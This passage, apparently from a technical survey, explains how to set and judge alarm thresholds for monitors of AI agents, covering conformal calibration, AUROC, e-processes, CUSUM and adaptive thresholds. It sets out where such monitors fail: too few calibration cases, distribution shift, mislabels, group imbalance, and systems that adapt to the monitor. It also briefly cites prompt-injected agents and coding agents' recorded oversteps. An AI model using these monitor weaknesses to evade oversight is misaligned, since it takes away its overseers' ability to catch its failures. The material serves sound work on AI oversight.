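The probability P is again over calibration sets, and δ is the chance of drawing a set that leads to a true rate above the limit. For each threshold, the company calculates an upper confidence bound U(λ, n, δ), which is above the true rate of false alarms with probability at least 1 − δ. It then picks the lowest threshold for which U(λ, n, δ) ≤ α.

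There are several ways to calculate the bound. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, while Bates and colleagues recommend an exact binomial calculation when each error either occurs or doesn't, as with false alarms. By the binomial calculation, if the true false alarm rate were 5%, the chance of at most one alarm among 99 safe tasks would be 3.9%, and the chance of at most two would be 12.2%. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, so the company can allow only one false alarm.

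| 99 safe tasks, 5% limit | On average | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration tasks that may set off an alarm | 4 | 1 |
| False alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 5% | 44% | 3.9% |

The extra confidence requires a higher threshold, so the monitor also misses more failures. Schirmer and colleagues suggest accepting this where a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration data.

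Neither guarantee gives the chance that a particular alarm is false, because that also depends on how common failures are. The company can use the limit to plan how many reviewers it needs, but not to justify deleting an agent's work after one alarm.

### How many safe cases a limit requires

The lowest false alarm limit α that a calibration set can support depends on its size. Even if the company sets the threshold at the highest safe score, so that none of the n calibration tasks sets off an alarm, the average rule still requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. The company therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration tasks.

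For the confident version, suppose the true false alarm rate were α. The chance that m independent safe tasks would all pass without an alarm is (1 − α)ᵐ, and this has to be no more than δ. Solving for m gives the minimum that Gao uses:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Limit on false alarms | Safe cases needed on average | Safe cases needed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
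| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are the minimum numbers of cases needed to set any threshold, and they don't indicate how many failures the monitor would catch. With so few cases, the threshold tends to be very high. One of Gao's tests, on recognising high-stakes requests to a language model, used 69 safe calibration cases and a 5% limit on false alarms. The threshold had to be the highest score among those safe cases, and a monitor combining text and activations then flagged only 0.7% of safe test cases.

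With fewer cases than the minimum, the only threshold that meets the limit is infinitely high, so the monitor never raises an alarm. This happened to *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, which had 50 calibration engines but needed 99 for an average limit of 1%. It also happened in Gao's test with an agent that used a web browser, where 23 independent safe cases were too few for either a 5% or a 10% limit. Gao refuses to count the absence of false alarms in such cases as a success. A company that reported only the 0% false alarm rate would hide that its monitor could not flag any failures.

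Coarse scores can prevent a monitor from ever raising an alarm, even when there are plenty of cases. Suppose a classifier rates tasks from 1 to 10 and gives 8% of safe tasks a 10. If the company limits false alarms to 5%, it cannot set the alarm to go off at 10, and no higher score exists. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports this problem with monitors that sort an agent's progress into a small number of risk states. With a 10% limit, 25 of 48 test runs raised no alarm on any task, because successful tasks had reached the riskiest state too often during calibration. On the benchmark where the method worked best, one setting detected 83.7% of failures with 8.8% false alarms.

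Another setting on that benchmark produced 11.2% false alarms, slightly above the 10% limit. The guarantee may still hold, since the rate measured in a finite test can exceed 10% by chance even when the true rate is lower.

### Limiting misses

The company can limit misses in the same way, but it needs labelled failures instead of safe tasks. A failure goes undetected if its highest score stays at or below the threshold. The company picks the highest threshold at which few enough of its labelled failures go undetected. To keep the average miss rate at or below 5% with 99 labelled failures, it can let at most 4 of them go undetected. Schirmer and colleagues say they know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on misses.

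The minimum numbers are the same as before but much harder to reach. To find 59 failures, the company would have to review about 1,180 randomly chosen tasks if 5% of tasks fail, or about 59,000 if 0.1% fail. Medicine has the same difficulty with rare diseases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes a data set with 31 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, when 59 would have been needed to limit missed diagnoses to 5% with 95% confidence. The paper avoids this minimum by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of the data. That assumption could be wrong, and 31 cases provide little data for checking it.

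Anthropic's 52 recorded oversteps by coding agents would also be too few. Even with a threshold so low that all 52 raise an alarm, they cannot support a limit on the miss rate below 5.6% at 95% confidence. The limit would also cover only the kinds of failure that people notice. Planting failures is an easier way to collect them, but the resulting limit covers planted failures and gives little information about others.

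Schirmer and colleagues tested a limit on the miss rate using solutions to mathematical problems, and the miss rate stayed within it. Strict limits led to many false alarms, especially on solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems. They link this to the large share of correct solutions, but the false alarm rate is calculated over correct solutions only, so their share does not by itself change it. Having few wrong solutions to calibrate on forces a more cautious threshold, which may explain the false alarms. The model's rare mistakes may also have been harder to recognise.

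If the company wants strict limits on both false alarms and missed failures, there may be no threshold that meets them. This can happen when the monitor's scores separate safe and failed tasks poorly, which calibration cannot correct.

### The limit holds even for a useless signal

A monitor that gave every task a random score would pass calibration. With a 5% limit on false alarms, it would flag about 5% of safe tasks and about 5% of failures. *ConfGuard* makes the same point about its own prediction model, which can be weak without pushing the average rate of false interventions above the limit. A weak model reduces only how much the monitor detects.

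The experiments by Schirmer and colleagues show how large that loss can be. They tested three collections of data:

| Data | What counts as a failure | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of mathematical problems | A wrong final answer | A model trained to judge reasoning steps |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | A person gets the model to respond harmfully | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier |
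| FineHarm | A harmful answer to a single request | A small model trained on this data to judge each token |

For MATH, the monitored models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, a much weaker model that solved only 26% of the problems. A third language model checked the final answers. The false alarm rates stayed within the limits for both models, and also on the other two data sets. As expected, the average rule detected more failures than the confident one.

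Detection depended heavily on the source of the scores. The monitors caught nearly all harmful answers on FineHarm but less than 80% on the red-teaming conversations, even with generous limits on false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor can only be as good as its signal. The two data sets also differ in length and in the kind of harm, so the comparison is not clean, but the result fits their finding on MATH that a specially trained judge far outperformed the solving model's own word probabilities.

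E-valuator is a more complex method than these simple thresholds and accumulates evidence from step to step. It detected more failures than they did in some of the tests, but it raised its alarms later.

### Why AUROC does not describe an alarm policy

Developers often report the quality of a signal as AUROC. This measure averages over all possible pairs of a failure and a safe case, whereas a company with a 5% limit cares only about how failures compare with the highest-scoring safe tasks. Two invented monitors show the difference:

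| | Scores | AUROC | Failures detected with at most 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 8% of safe tasks score above every failure, and the rest score below every failure | 0.92 | None |
| Monitor B | Half the failures score above every safe task, and the other half score like safe tasks | 0.75 | At least half |

Monitor A has the higher AUROC, but it catches no failures at a 5% limit, because its threshold has to lie among the top 8% of safe tasks and no failure scores that high. Something like this can happen with real data, as Gao's activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected no failures.

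In another experiment, Gao retrained a monitor that predicted whether a model would refuse a request, focusing the training on the range below 10% false alarms. The monitor's AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% limit it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, obtained after Gao had already inspected the test data, and a similar attempt for a 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%. The retraining method therefore can't be recommended in general.

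Activation monitors did fairly well in Gao's two simpler tests, which covered high-stakes requests and refusals. Monitors that combined activations with other information had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, respectively. At a 5% limit, they detected 64% and 72% of cases, clearly more than monitors without activations. Reporting only the AUROCs would give little idea that these monitors missed more than a quarter of cases in each test.

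### Calibrating on the unit that sets off the alarm

Calibration limits false alarms per case, so the company has to decide whether a case is a single step or a whole task. If it calibrates on single steps, false alarms accumulate over a task. Calibrating on the highest score in each task avoids this without assuming that steps are independent, because that score already reflects how the steps of real tasks depend on one another. The drawback is that 99 tasks of ten steps provide only 99 calibration cases instead of 990.

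A limit on the false alarm rate per task holds only while tasks stay about the same length. Suppose the company sets the threshold so that 5% of tasks with ten independent steps raise a false alarm, and engineers then start assigning tasks with forty steps. The false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, even though individual steps look no more suspicious than before.

Gao tested an agent exposed to hidden malicious instructions and, unusually, scored the monitor on sets of ten attempts at the same case. A set counted as a false alarm if at least one safe attempt crossed the threshold, and as a detection if at least one unsafe attempt did. A case with both safe and unsafe attempts counted toward both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. This scoring suits a system that may retry a task up to ten times, but most agents run a task once. The test also did not simulate a monitor that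 stops the agent at the first alarm.

The detection rate depended heavily on the choice of unit. At the 5% limit, a monitor that used only the visible text and related information detected 2 of 38 unsafe cases across ten attempts. When Gao later repeated the analysis with only the first attempt at each case, it detected 5 of 14. Gao could have picked any of the ten attempts, but only four had enough safe cases to set a threshold, and detection among those four ranged from 5% to 36%. These numbers are too small to show how well such monitors would do in ordinary use.

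### When new tasks differ from the calibration set

The same test shows what can happen when the calibration set does not match later cases. Gao set thresholds for a 10% limit using 100 safe cases, with 95% confidence that the true rate would be no higher. On 75 new cases with safe attempts, the three main monitors raised false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0%. (The monitor with the AUROC of 0.92 was a separate one, which raised no false alarms at this limit and detected 4 of the 38 unsafe cases.)

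This many false alarms is unlikely to be bad luck. Gao calculates that if both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of at least 14 false alarms in 75 cases would have been 0.17%. Both sets used the same agent and thresholds but different user tasks. The shortage of unsafe cases in this test does not affect the false alarms, which can only occur in safe cases.

A company should expect to recalibrate whenever it changes the agent, its tools or the kind of work it assigns. The guarantee that holds on average requires exchangeable tasks, and the one that holds with a stated confidence requires the stronger condition that tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution. Ninety-nine tasks made up of ten jobs, each repeated about ten times, are not independent and contain much less information than ninety-nine separate jobs would. The error limit also stops holding if the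 monitored system adapts to the monitor, because its scores then no longer resemble those in the calibration set.

### Wrong labels

Calibration treats the labels as correct, and different labelling mistakes have different effects. Suppose five of the 99 tasks labelled safe were unnoticed failures with the five highest scores. The fifth-highest score becomes the threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm on any truly safe task in the set. The limit on false alarms holds, but the monitor may miss every failure that scores no higher than the threshold.

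The opposite mistake, labeling safe tasks as failures, can push the false alarm rate above the limit. Suppose the company has 104 safe tasks, and a reviewer who trusts the monitor mislabels the five with the highest scores as failures. Calibrating on the other 99 sets the threshold at their fifth-highest score, which is the tenth-highest of all 104. The average false alarm rate is then 10/105, or 9.5%, almost twice the 5% limit.

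When an alarm stops a task, nobody finds out whether it would have ended well, so a company may recalibrate only on tasks that finished. Those tasks all scored below the old threshold, so the new threshold will be lower, and each later recalibration will lower it further, even if reviewers make no mistakes. To prevent this, engineers also have to judge the tasks that the monitor stopped and return the safe ones to the calibration set.

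### A limit for everyone and a limit for each group

Even with correct labels and matching data, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over all cases. Suppose 50 of the company's 950 safe tasks each day involve a database, and the monitor tends to flag commands that change a database. With a false alarm rate of 2%, all 19 false alarms could fall on these tasks. They would interrupt 38% of the database team's safe tasks and none of anyone else's. Gao found a smaller imbalance. At the 5% limit, one monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe cases overall, but on 14.3% of those in which the agent used the messaging program Slack.

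A limit on the average rate of misses can also allow a much higher rate among the most dangerous cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose tool calls consist of several fields, such as the recipient, subject and text of an email. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may try to change any of these fields, but a changed recipient or bank account is much more dangerous than a changed sentence. A monitor might guarantee that the harmful fields it misses make up at most a share α of all fields. If one type of field makes up a share p of the total, up to α/p of the fields of that type could still be harmful and missed. In the paper's data, fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of 1% could allow about 8% of these fields to be harmful and missed.

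In one test, the overall error rate was 2.9%, below the 10% limit, but the monitor let through every attacked field that determined where an action went.

Rahman and colleagues solve this by calibrating a separate threshold for each type of field. For destinations, they had 145 to 531 calibration fields per model, enough for an average limit of 1%. At most 0.3% of these fields were harmful and got through. These figures come from a diagnostic score that used knowledge of the attacker's text, which a real monitor would not have.

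Setting a separate threshold for each group requires enough data from that group, and the most dangerous groups may be the smallest. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 calibration fields containing passwords or other credentials, and sometimes none. The lowest error-rate limit they could have guaranteed for credentials alone averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They therefore combine types that are too rare with other high-risk types, so the guarantee again applies to an average, which can hide a problem in one type.

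Dividing the cases finely enough leaves a single task in each group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Once the company has labelled enough safe database tasks, it can promise its database team a limit on false alarms across such tasks, though not for the particular task an engineer is about to start.

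## False alarms and delays over a long run

For the company in the example, a 2% limit on false alarms per task can still mean about 570 false alarms a month. Engineers who run a monitor for months need to know how often it will interrupt them and how long a real failure will go unnoticed. They can't get either figure from the theory of crash detectors, which sets no limit on when an eventually perfect detector makes its last mistake.

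### Putting numbers on "eventually"

Chen and colleagues point out that a detector that takes an hour to suspect a crashed server can still be used to solve consensus, but is useless to a program that must reach many decisions a minute. They therefore describe a detector by three measurements:

- Detection time runs from a crash to the moment when the detector starts to suspect the process permanently.
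- Mistake recurrence time runs from the start of one wrong suspicion to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration is the time the detector takes to withdraw a wrong suspicion.

The share of time a detector is right can't replace the last two measures. Suppose one detector wrongly suspects a healthy server for one 4-minute stretch in every 16 minutes, and another for one 1-minute stretch in every 4. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. The difference matters a lot if every suspicion triggers a disruptive takeover, but hardly at all if a program only occasionally checks whether the server is up.

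Chen and colleagues also change how the timeout works. In the usual scheme, the timer starts when a heartbeat arrives, so if the last heartbeat before a crash is slow, the receiver takes longer to suspect the crash. Their detector instead bases its deadlines on when heartbeats are sent. The sender emits a heartbeat every η seconds. If the receiver has not received that heartbeat or a newer one within a fixed δ seconds of the sending time, it starts to suspect the sender. The receiver therefore detects a crash within η + δ seconds, however slow the network is. The basic version needs synchronised clocks.

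In one example, the detector must detect a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. The procedure gives η = 9.97 seconds and δ = 20.03 seconds.

Mistakes are rare because each one requires three heartbeats to be missing at the same deadline, those sent 20.03, 10.06 and 0.09 seconds before it. The first two are missing only if the network lost them, and each has a 1% chance of being lost. The third could also still be on its way, so it has about a 2.1% chance of being missing. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 2.1 in a million. With a deadline every 9.97 seconds, that is one mistake in about 55 days.

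This calculation assumes that the network loses each heartbeat independently. A fault that stops all messages for half a minute would block all three heartbeats, so mistakes could be much more frequent in practice. The limit is also an average, so it allows three mistakes in one day followed by three months without any. Chen and colleagues suggest regularly estimating losses and delays from recent heartbeats and recalculating the settings, because a company's network behaves differently at night than during working hours.

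### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

Monitors of AI systems score behaviour instead of timing heartbeats, and engineers often test those scores repeatedly. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows that repeated testing can go badly wrong. Many companies use a strong language model as a judge to score their product's answers. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed, for instance through a provider update. To detect a change in the judge, Li has it regularly re-score the same 200 human-rated items, so a lasting shift in the gap between its scores and the human ones must come from the judge.

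According to Li, standard industry practice is to apply an ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate to a rolling window of recent gaps and repeat it whenever a new gap arrives. This test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed in one dataset, and 67% in the other. The 5% rate applies to a single test, but the monitor had over 200 chances to raise a false alarm in each stream.

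An e-process avoids this problem by treating evidence as money won in fair bets. Suppose 10% of a healthy agent's tool calls fail, and 50% fail once the agent malfunctions. A bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each call. If the call fails, the money is multiplied by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and if it succeeds, by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. While the agent is healthy, the average multiplier is

0.1 · 5 + 0.9 · 5/9 = 1,

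so the bettor can't expect a profit. If the agent malfunctions, the money tends to grow.

More generally, an e-process is an amount of money that never becomes negative and that, as long as the system is healthy, is worth at most 1 on average whenever the bettor stops. Suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching 100 units, and p is the chance of ever getting there. The plan is then worth at least 100p on average, and since it can't be worth more than 1, p is at most 1%. This is Ville's inequality. In general, if Mₜ is the money after t steps,

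P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

A monitor that raises an alarm when the money reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every call and runs forever. If the agent malfunctions from the start, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.51 per call, so the monitor needs about ln 100 / 0.51 ≈ 9 calls to raise the alarm.

In Li's experiment, an e-process with a 10% limit on false alarms raised them in 3% of the unchanged streams. It detected a real update of the judge model in 97% of streams on the first dataset and 83% on the second. A classical change detector whose threshold Li had calibrated on 60 unchanged streams also kept false alarms below 10%, but it detected the update in only 8% and 40%. The e-process's median delay on the first dataset was 498 product answers, during which the judge re-scored about 100 of the fixed items.

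The bets in the tool-call example are fair only if exactly 10% of healthy calls fail, and engineers rarely know the rate that precisely. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses bets that are fair for a range of probabilities. In its example, a simulated agent moves along a line, and each intended move to the right should succeed with a probability between 65% and 85%. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.1 on success and by 0.4 otherwise is fair over this range, because even at 85% the average multiplier is 0.995. If wind raises the success rate to 95%, the average multiplier is 1.065 and the monitor eventually raises an alarm.

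In this example, rightward moves now succeed more often than expected, so the model no longer describes the environment and the alarm is correct. Someone still has to find out whether the mismatch is harmful. Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors in 925 cases across 23 environments and report that the monitors detected mismatches much faster than earlier designs and missed fewer of them.

### When the odds are only estimates

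Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply the betting idea to single agent tasks. A verifier, such as another language model, scores each step of a task. E-valuator then calculates

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ),

where p₀ is the probability density of the scores so far in tasks that will fail, and p₁ is the density in tasks that will succeed. If both were known exactly, this ratio would be an e-process, and none would accumulate evidence of failure faster on average, measured by the logarithm.

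These densities are unknown, so E-valuator estimates their ratio from labelled tasks. Errors in the estimate can make the bets slightly favourable even on healthy tasks, and an alarm at 1/α then loses its guarantee. E-valuator therefore calibrates its threshold on the highest ratio from each task in a separate set of successful tasks, much as one would calibrate a single threshold on raw scores. The guarantee comes from this calibration, and the betting theory only supplies a better score.

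The following results are for HotpotQA, a set of questions, with a 40% limit on false alarms:

| Score and threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores, uncalibrated threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's raw scores, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

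E-valuator detected the most failures among the methods that stayed within the 40% limit. But it also raised far more false alarms than the calibrated raw scores, so the two detection rates don't show which signal would detect more failures at the same false alarm rate. A 40% limit is also too high for most uses.

Stopping tasks early can also lose correct answers. On a set of mathematical problems, E-valuator saved 16% of the tokens, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%, a loss of about one correct answer in seven. Stopping tasks based on the verifier's scores alone saved less than 2% of the tokens, with a similar loss.

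It is unclear whether E-valuator raises alarms earlier than a simple threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues found that, at a 30% false alarm limit, it took 5.5 steps on average to raise an alarm, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found the opposite, but they tested different agents and verifiers, and their average leaves out undetected failures. In their tests, one version of E-valuator also exceeded false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on one of two models.

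E-valuator's guarantee covers one task at a time, so false alarms still add up from day to day. To limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole year, it would need to run a single e-process for that year.

### Why an early start can make a test slow

A bettor who keeps betting on a malfunction while the agent is healthy loses almost everything. In the tool-call example, the logarithm of the money falls by 0.37 per healthy call on average. After 1,000 healthy calls, the bettor has about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ units left. If the agent then malfunctions, the monitor needs about 730 more calls to reach 100 units, compared with 9 if it had started when the malfunction began.

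The company can avoid most of this delay by dividing the initial unit among many bettors, each of whom starts betting at a different call. The bettor who starts at call k receives 1/(k(k + 1)) units, so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These shares add up to 1, so the bettors' total is still an e-process and the 1% limit still holds. If the malfunction begins at call 1,000, the bettor who starts there has about a millionth of a unit and must multiply it by 100 million, which takes about 36 calls.

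The delay still grows with the length of the healthy run, though slowly, and reaches about 63 calls for a malfunction at call 1,000,000. Some growth is unavoidable, because if nine failed calls in a row were always enough for an alarm, a healthy agent would eventually set off a false alarm by chance.

### CUSUM: false alarms at a limited frequency

A company that can live with an occasional false alarm can keep the delay short no matter how long the monitor has been running. The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. At each step, the monitor calculates the logarithm of the bettor's multiplier,

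ℓₜ = ln(probability of the observation after a failure / its probability before),

and updates a running sum that can't fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), starting from S₀ = 0.

It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h, and then starts again from zero. In the tool-call example, a failed call adds ln 5 = 1.61 and a successful one subtracts 0.59:

| Call | Result | Change | Sum |
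|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeds | −0.59 | 0 |
| 2 | Fails | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Succeeds | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 4 | Succeeds | −0.59 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Succeeds | −0.59 | 0 |
| 6 | Fails | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 7 | Fails | +1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | Succeeds | −0.59 | 2.63 |
| 9 | Fails | +1.61 | 4.24 |

The floor at zero tops up the bettor's money to 1 unit whenever it falls below that, so a long healthy run leaves no losses to recover. But the free money removes the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, because a bettor with endless new funds will eventually reach any target.

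The average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least eʰ calls when the CUSUM alarm threshold is h. This follows from a betting argument in which a new bettor joins with 1 unit before every call, and all the bettors place the same fair bets. Because the bets are fair, after t calls on a healthy agent the group holds, on average, the t units its members brought in. The CUSUM sum is the logarithm of the richest bettor's money, or zero if nobody has more than 1 unit. At a false alarm the sum has reached h, so the richest bettor, and therefore the group, has at least eʰ units. Since the group's money equals the number of calls on average, a false alarm must take at least eʰ calls on average.

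After a failure, the sum grows by the average value of ℓ under failure, the information per step. The delay is therefore roughly

h / (information per step).

If the company wants an average of at least 10,000 calls between false alarms, it sets h = ln 10,000 = 9.21. The information per step in the example is about 0.5, so the monitor detects a malfunction after about 18 calls. Raising h to ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 makes false alarms a hundred times rarer and adds only about nine calls to the delay.

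If a monitor raises one false alarm per 10,000 calls on average, an agent that makes 500 calls a day will trigger one about every 20 days. The gaps between false alarms vary, so the chance of one in the first 1,000 calls is still about 10%.

Statisticians also use the sum of all the bettors' money instead of the richest bettor's money. This sum is an example of an e-detector. If the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches 10,000, a false alarm again takes at least 10,000 steps on average. The bets only need to be fair when the system behaves healthily, so the company can use bets like those of Kurečka and colleagues when it knows the healthy probabilities only within a range.

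Both methods depend on a correct description of healthy behaviour. If an unreliable external service raises the share of failed calls to 30% while the agent is working properly, the CUSUM rises by 0.07 per call on average. False alarms then come fewer than 100 calls apart, instead of at least 10,000.

### Comparing these promises with perfect detection

| Detector | False alarms if a healthy system runs forever |
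|---|---|
| Perfect | None |
| E-process with an alarm at 100 | None, with a probability of at least 99% |
| Eventually perfect | A finite but unknown number |
| CUSUM with h = ln 10,000 | No end of them, at least 10,000 steps apart on average |

An e-process comes closest to a perfect detector because its guarantee covers the whole run, but even a 1% chance of a false alarm matters when a company runs many monitors. If the company monitors 500 agents for their entire working lives, each with its own e-process set to that 1% limit, it should expect up to five false alarms on average. If only one agent ever malfunctions, most of the alarms could be false. A single alarm therefore can't justify deleting an agent's work, whereas an alarm from a perfect detector could. A perfect detector also eventually flags every crashed process, while an e-process may never detect a failure that its bets don't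 cover.

Any particular alarm from CUSUM or an eventually perfect detector may be wrong, but only the eventually perfect detector stops making mistakes at some point. However, CUSUM's limit on false alarms applies from the first day, so the company can plan how many engineers it needs to check alarms.

The two kinds of guarantee also depend on different assumptions. An eventually perfect detector is possible only if delays eventually stay below some limit, even an unknown one. The statistical guarantees hold only if the description of healthy behaviour stays correct, but an AI agent's healthy behaviour can change with each new model, tool or type of task.

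### CUSUM on AI agents

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) uses CUSUM to monitor AI agents without knowing the probabilities that the run-length formula needs. A small neural network trained only on healthy runs predicts features of the next step, including the content of the output, the model's uncertainty about its words, and which tool it calls. The monitor subtracts a fixed allowance from the prediction error and adds the result to a sum that can't fall below zero. Since the prediction error is not a logarithm of probabilities, eʰ can't be used to estimate how often false alarms occur. Dubey instead sets the threshold from the highest sums in healthy runs, which limits the share of runs with a false alarm.

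Adding up evidence helps more when the failure lasts longer. In 1,002 runs with injected failures, Dubey's monitor detected 9 percentage points more failures than a simpler one without memory when the run ended within three steps of the failure's start, and 40 points more when the run continued for at least nine steps. In a collection of agent runs from another project, 61% of failures ended within three steps, and the monitor detected only 4.8% of all failures with its threshold set for 5% false alarms.

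The monitor also depended heavily on its description of healthy behaviour. When Dubey calibrated it on one language model and used it on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs.

Dubey's most successful repairs relied on fixed programs rather than CUSUM alarms. These programs recalculate an agent's stated total from the results its tools returned and check that it made every required call. On the same runs, recalculating the totals caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the CUSUM monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms.

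Dubey then returned 55 incorrect runs to the last step that had gathered facts and let the agent continue. Retrying without further information corrected 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right answer, corrected 45%. Across all 120 runs, task success rose from 52% to 73%, and the repairs broke no correct run.

Repairs after CUSUM alarms achieved less. In a test with 25 runs and five kinds of injected failure, retrying fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but none of the others. If a tool is broken, for example, it fails again on the second attempt. Stopping a run can still be useful. With the alarms, agents caught in a loop stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

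### Thresholds that keep adapting

Instead of fixing a threshold in advance, a monitor can adjust it as results come in. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, do this for robots whose control model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The monitor gives each attempt at a task a peak score M between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if M exceeds the threshold τ. After every successful attempt, it updates the threshold:

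τ ← τ + η(1[M > τ] − α),

where 1[M > τ] is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 10% and a step size η of 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. Nine quiet successes therefore cancel out one false alarm, which keeps the rate near one in ten.

Suppose F of the first N successes set off an alarm. The threshold has then moved by η(F − αN) in total. It can't move far, because above 1 no score sets off an alarm and the threshold can only fall, while below 0 every score does and it can only rise. Its whole range is at most 1 + η wide, which gives

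|F/N − α| ≤ (1 + η)/(ηN) = 21/N.

After 1,000 successes, the false alarm rate so far must be within 2.1 percentage points of the target. This holds for any sequence of scores, even if the robot, its surroundings and the monitor all change. But after 100 successes, the limit is 21 points on either side, which is practically no limit. The formula also limits only the average rate, so a week with many false alarms can be offset by weeks with few. It doesn't limit missed failures.

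In simulations with changing light, objects and camera positions, false alarm rates were between 8.2% and 8.9% across the test suites. When both the light and the objects changed, the rates rose to between 19% and 37%. In those conditions the robot failed in roughly half to three quarters of its attempts, depending on the suite, so the monitor had few successes to learn from. At a failure rate of 77%, for example, a block of 60 attempts contains only about 14 successes. The formula still holds because it averages over all conditions.

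Jadhav and colleagues also tried updating the threshold after every attempt, including failures. The false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor detected only 29.4% of failures, compared with 94.1% when it updated only after successes. Under this rule, each correct alarm raises the threshold as if it had been false. If 30% of attempts fail and the monitor flags all of them, the rule keeps raising the threshold until only about 10% of all attempts set off an alarm, so most failures go undetected.

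A better threshold doesn't help if failures no longer score higher than successes. On 434 recorded runs of real robots, Jadhav and colleagues found that a monitor trained on one task had an AUROC of only 0.536 after a switch to another task or model version. Refitting the last layer of the monitor's network after every run raised the AUROC to 0.656. They report no false alarm rates for the real robots, because five calibration runs were too few to set a 10% threshold.

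The heartbeat scheme that lengthens its timeout after each false alarm never shortens it. Its false alarms can eventually stop, but a single bad hour on the network can permanently slow detection. Jadhav and colleagues' monitor never stops raising false alarms, but its threshold comes back down after a bad period, so it can become sensitive again.

Both methods require feedback on which alarms were wrong. A late heartbeat automatically shows that a suspicion was wrong. Jadhav and colleagues' monitor only observes, so the robot continues after an alarm, and its continued run shows whether the alarm was false. If alarms stop tasks, engineers first have to judge whether those alarms were correct, just as they do for recalibration.

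## Measured error rates when failures are rare

When failures are rare, a monitor with a low false alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms. The monitor in the company's example detects 80% of failures and flags 2% of healthy tasks. There, 5% of tasks fail, and 40 of the 59 daily alarms are real. If only one task in 1,000 failed, the same monitor would raise about 25 false alarms for every real one.

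### How many alarms are real

Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real failure. It depends on the base rate b, the detection rate D and the false alarm rate F:

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

Suppose an AI developer runs 10 million agent tasks and 100 of them go seriously wrong. A monitor that detects 90% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% would catch 90 of the failures, but it would also flag about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900 tasks. Only 90 of its roughly 10,090 alarms would be real, a precision of about 0.9%.

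For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only 90 false alarms. That requires a false alarm rate of 90/9,999,900, or about nine in a million. If its false alarm rate stayed the same, catching all 100 failures would bring the monitor's precision to only 1%.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
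| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Around 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for attacks. Attacks are such a small share of recorded events that the usefulness of these systems depends mainly on how rarely they raise false alarms.

A monitor with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful. An alarm multiplies the odds of a failure by D/F, here 900, and the monitor narrows 10 million runs down to about 10,000 that contain nine-tenths of the failures. A second, slower check can then examine those runs. If it keeps 80% of the real alarms and removes 95% of the false ones, 72 real and 500 false alarms remain, and precision rises to about 13%. However, the second check misses 18 failures that the monitor had caught.

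### Misses that nobody sees

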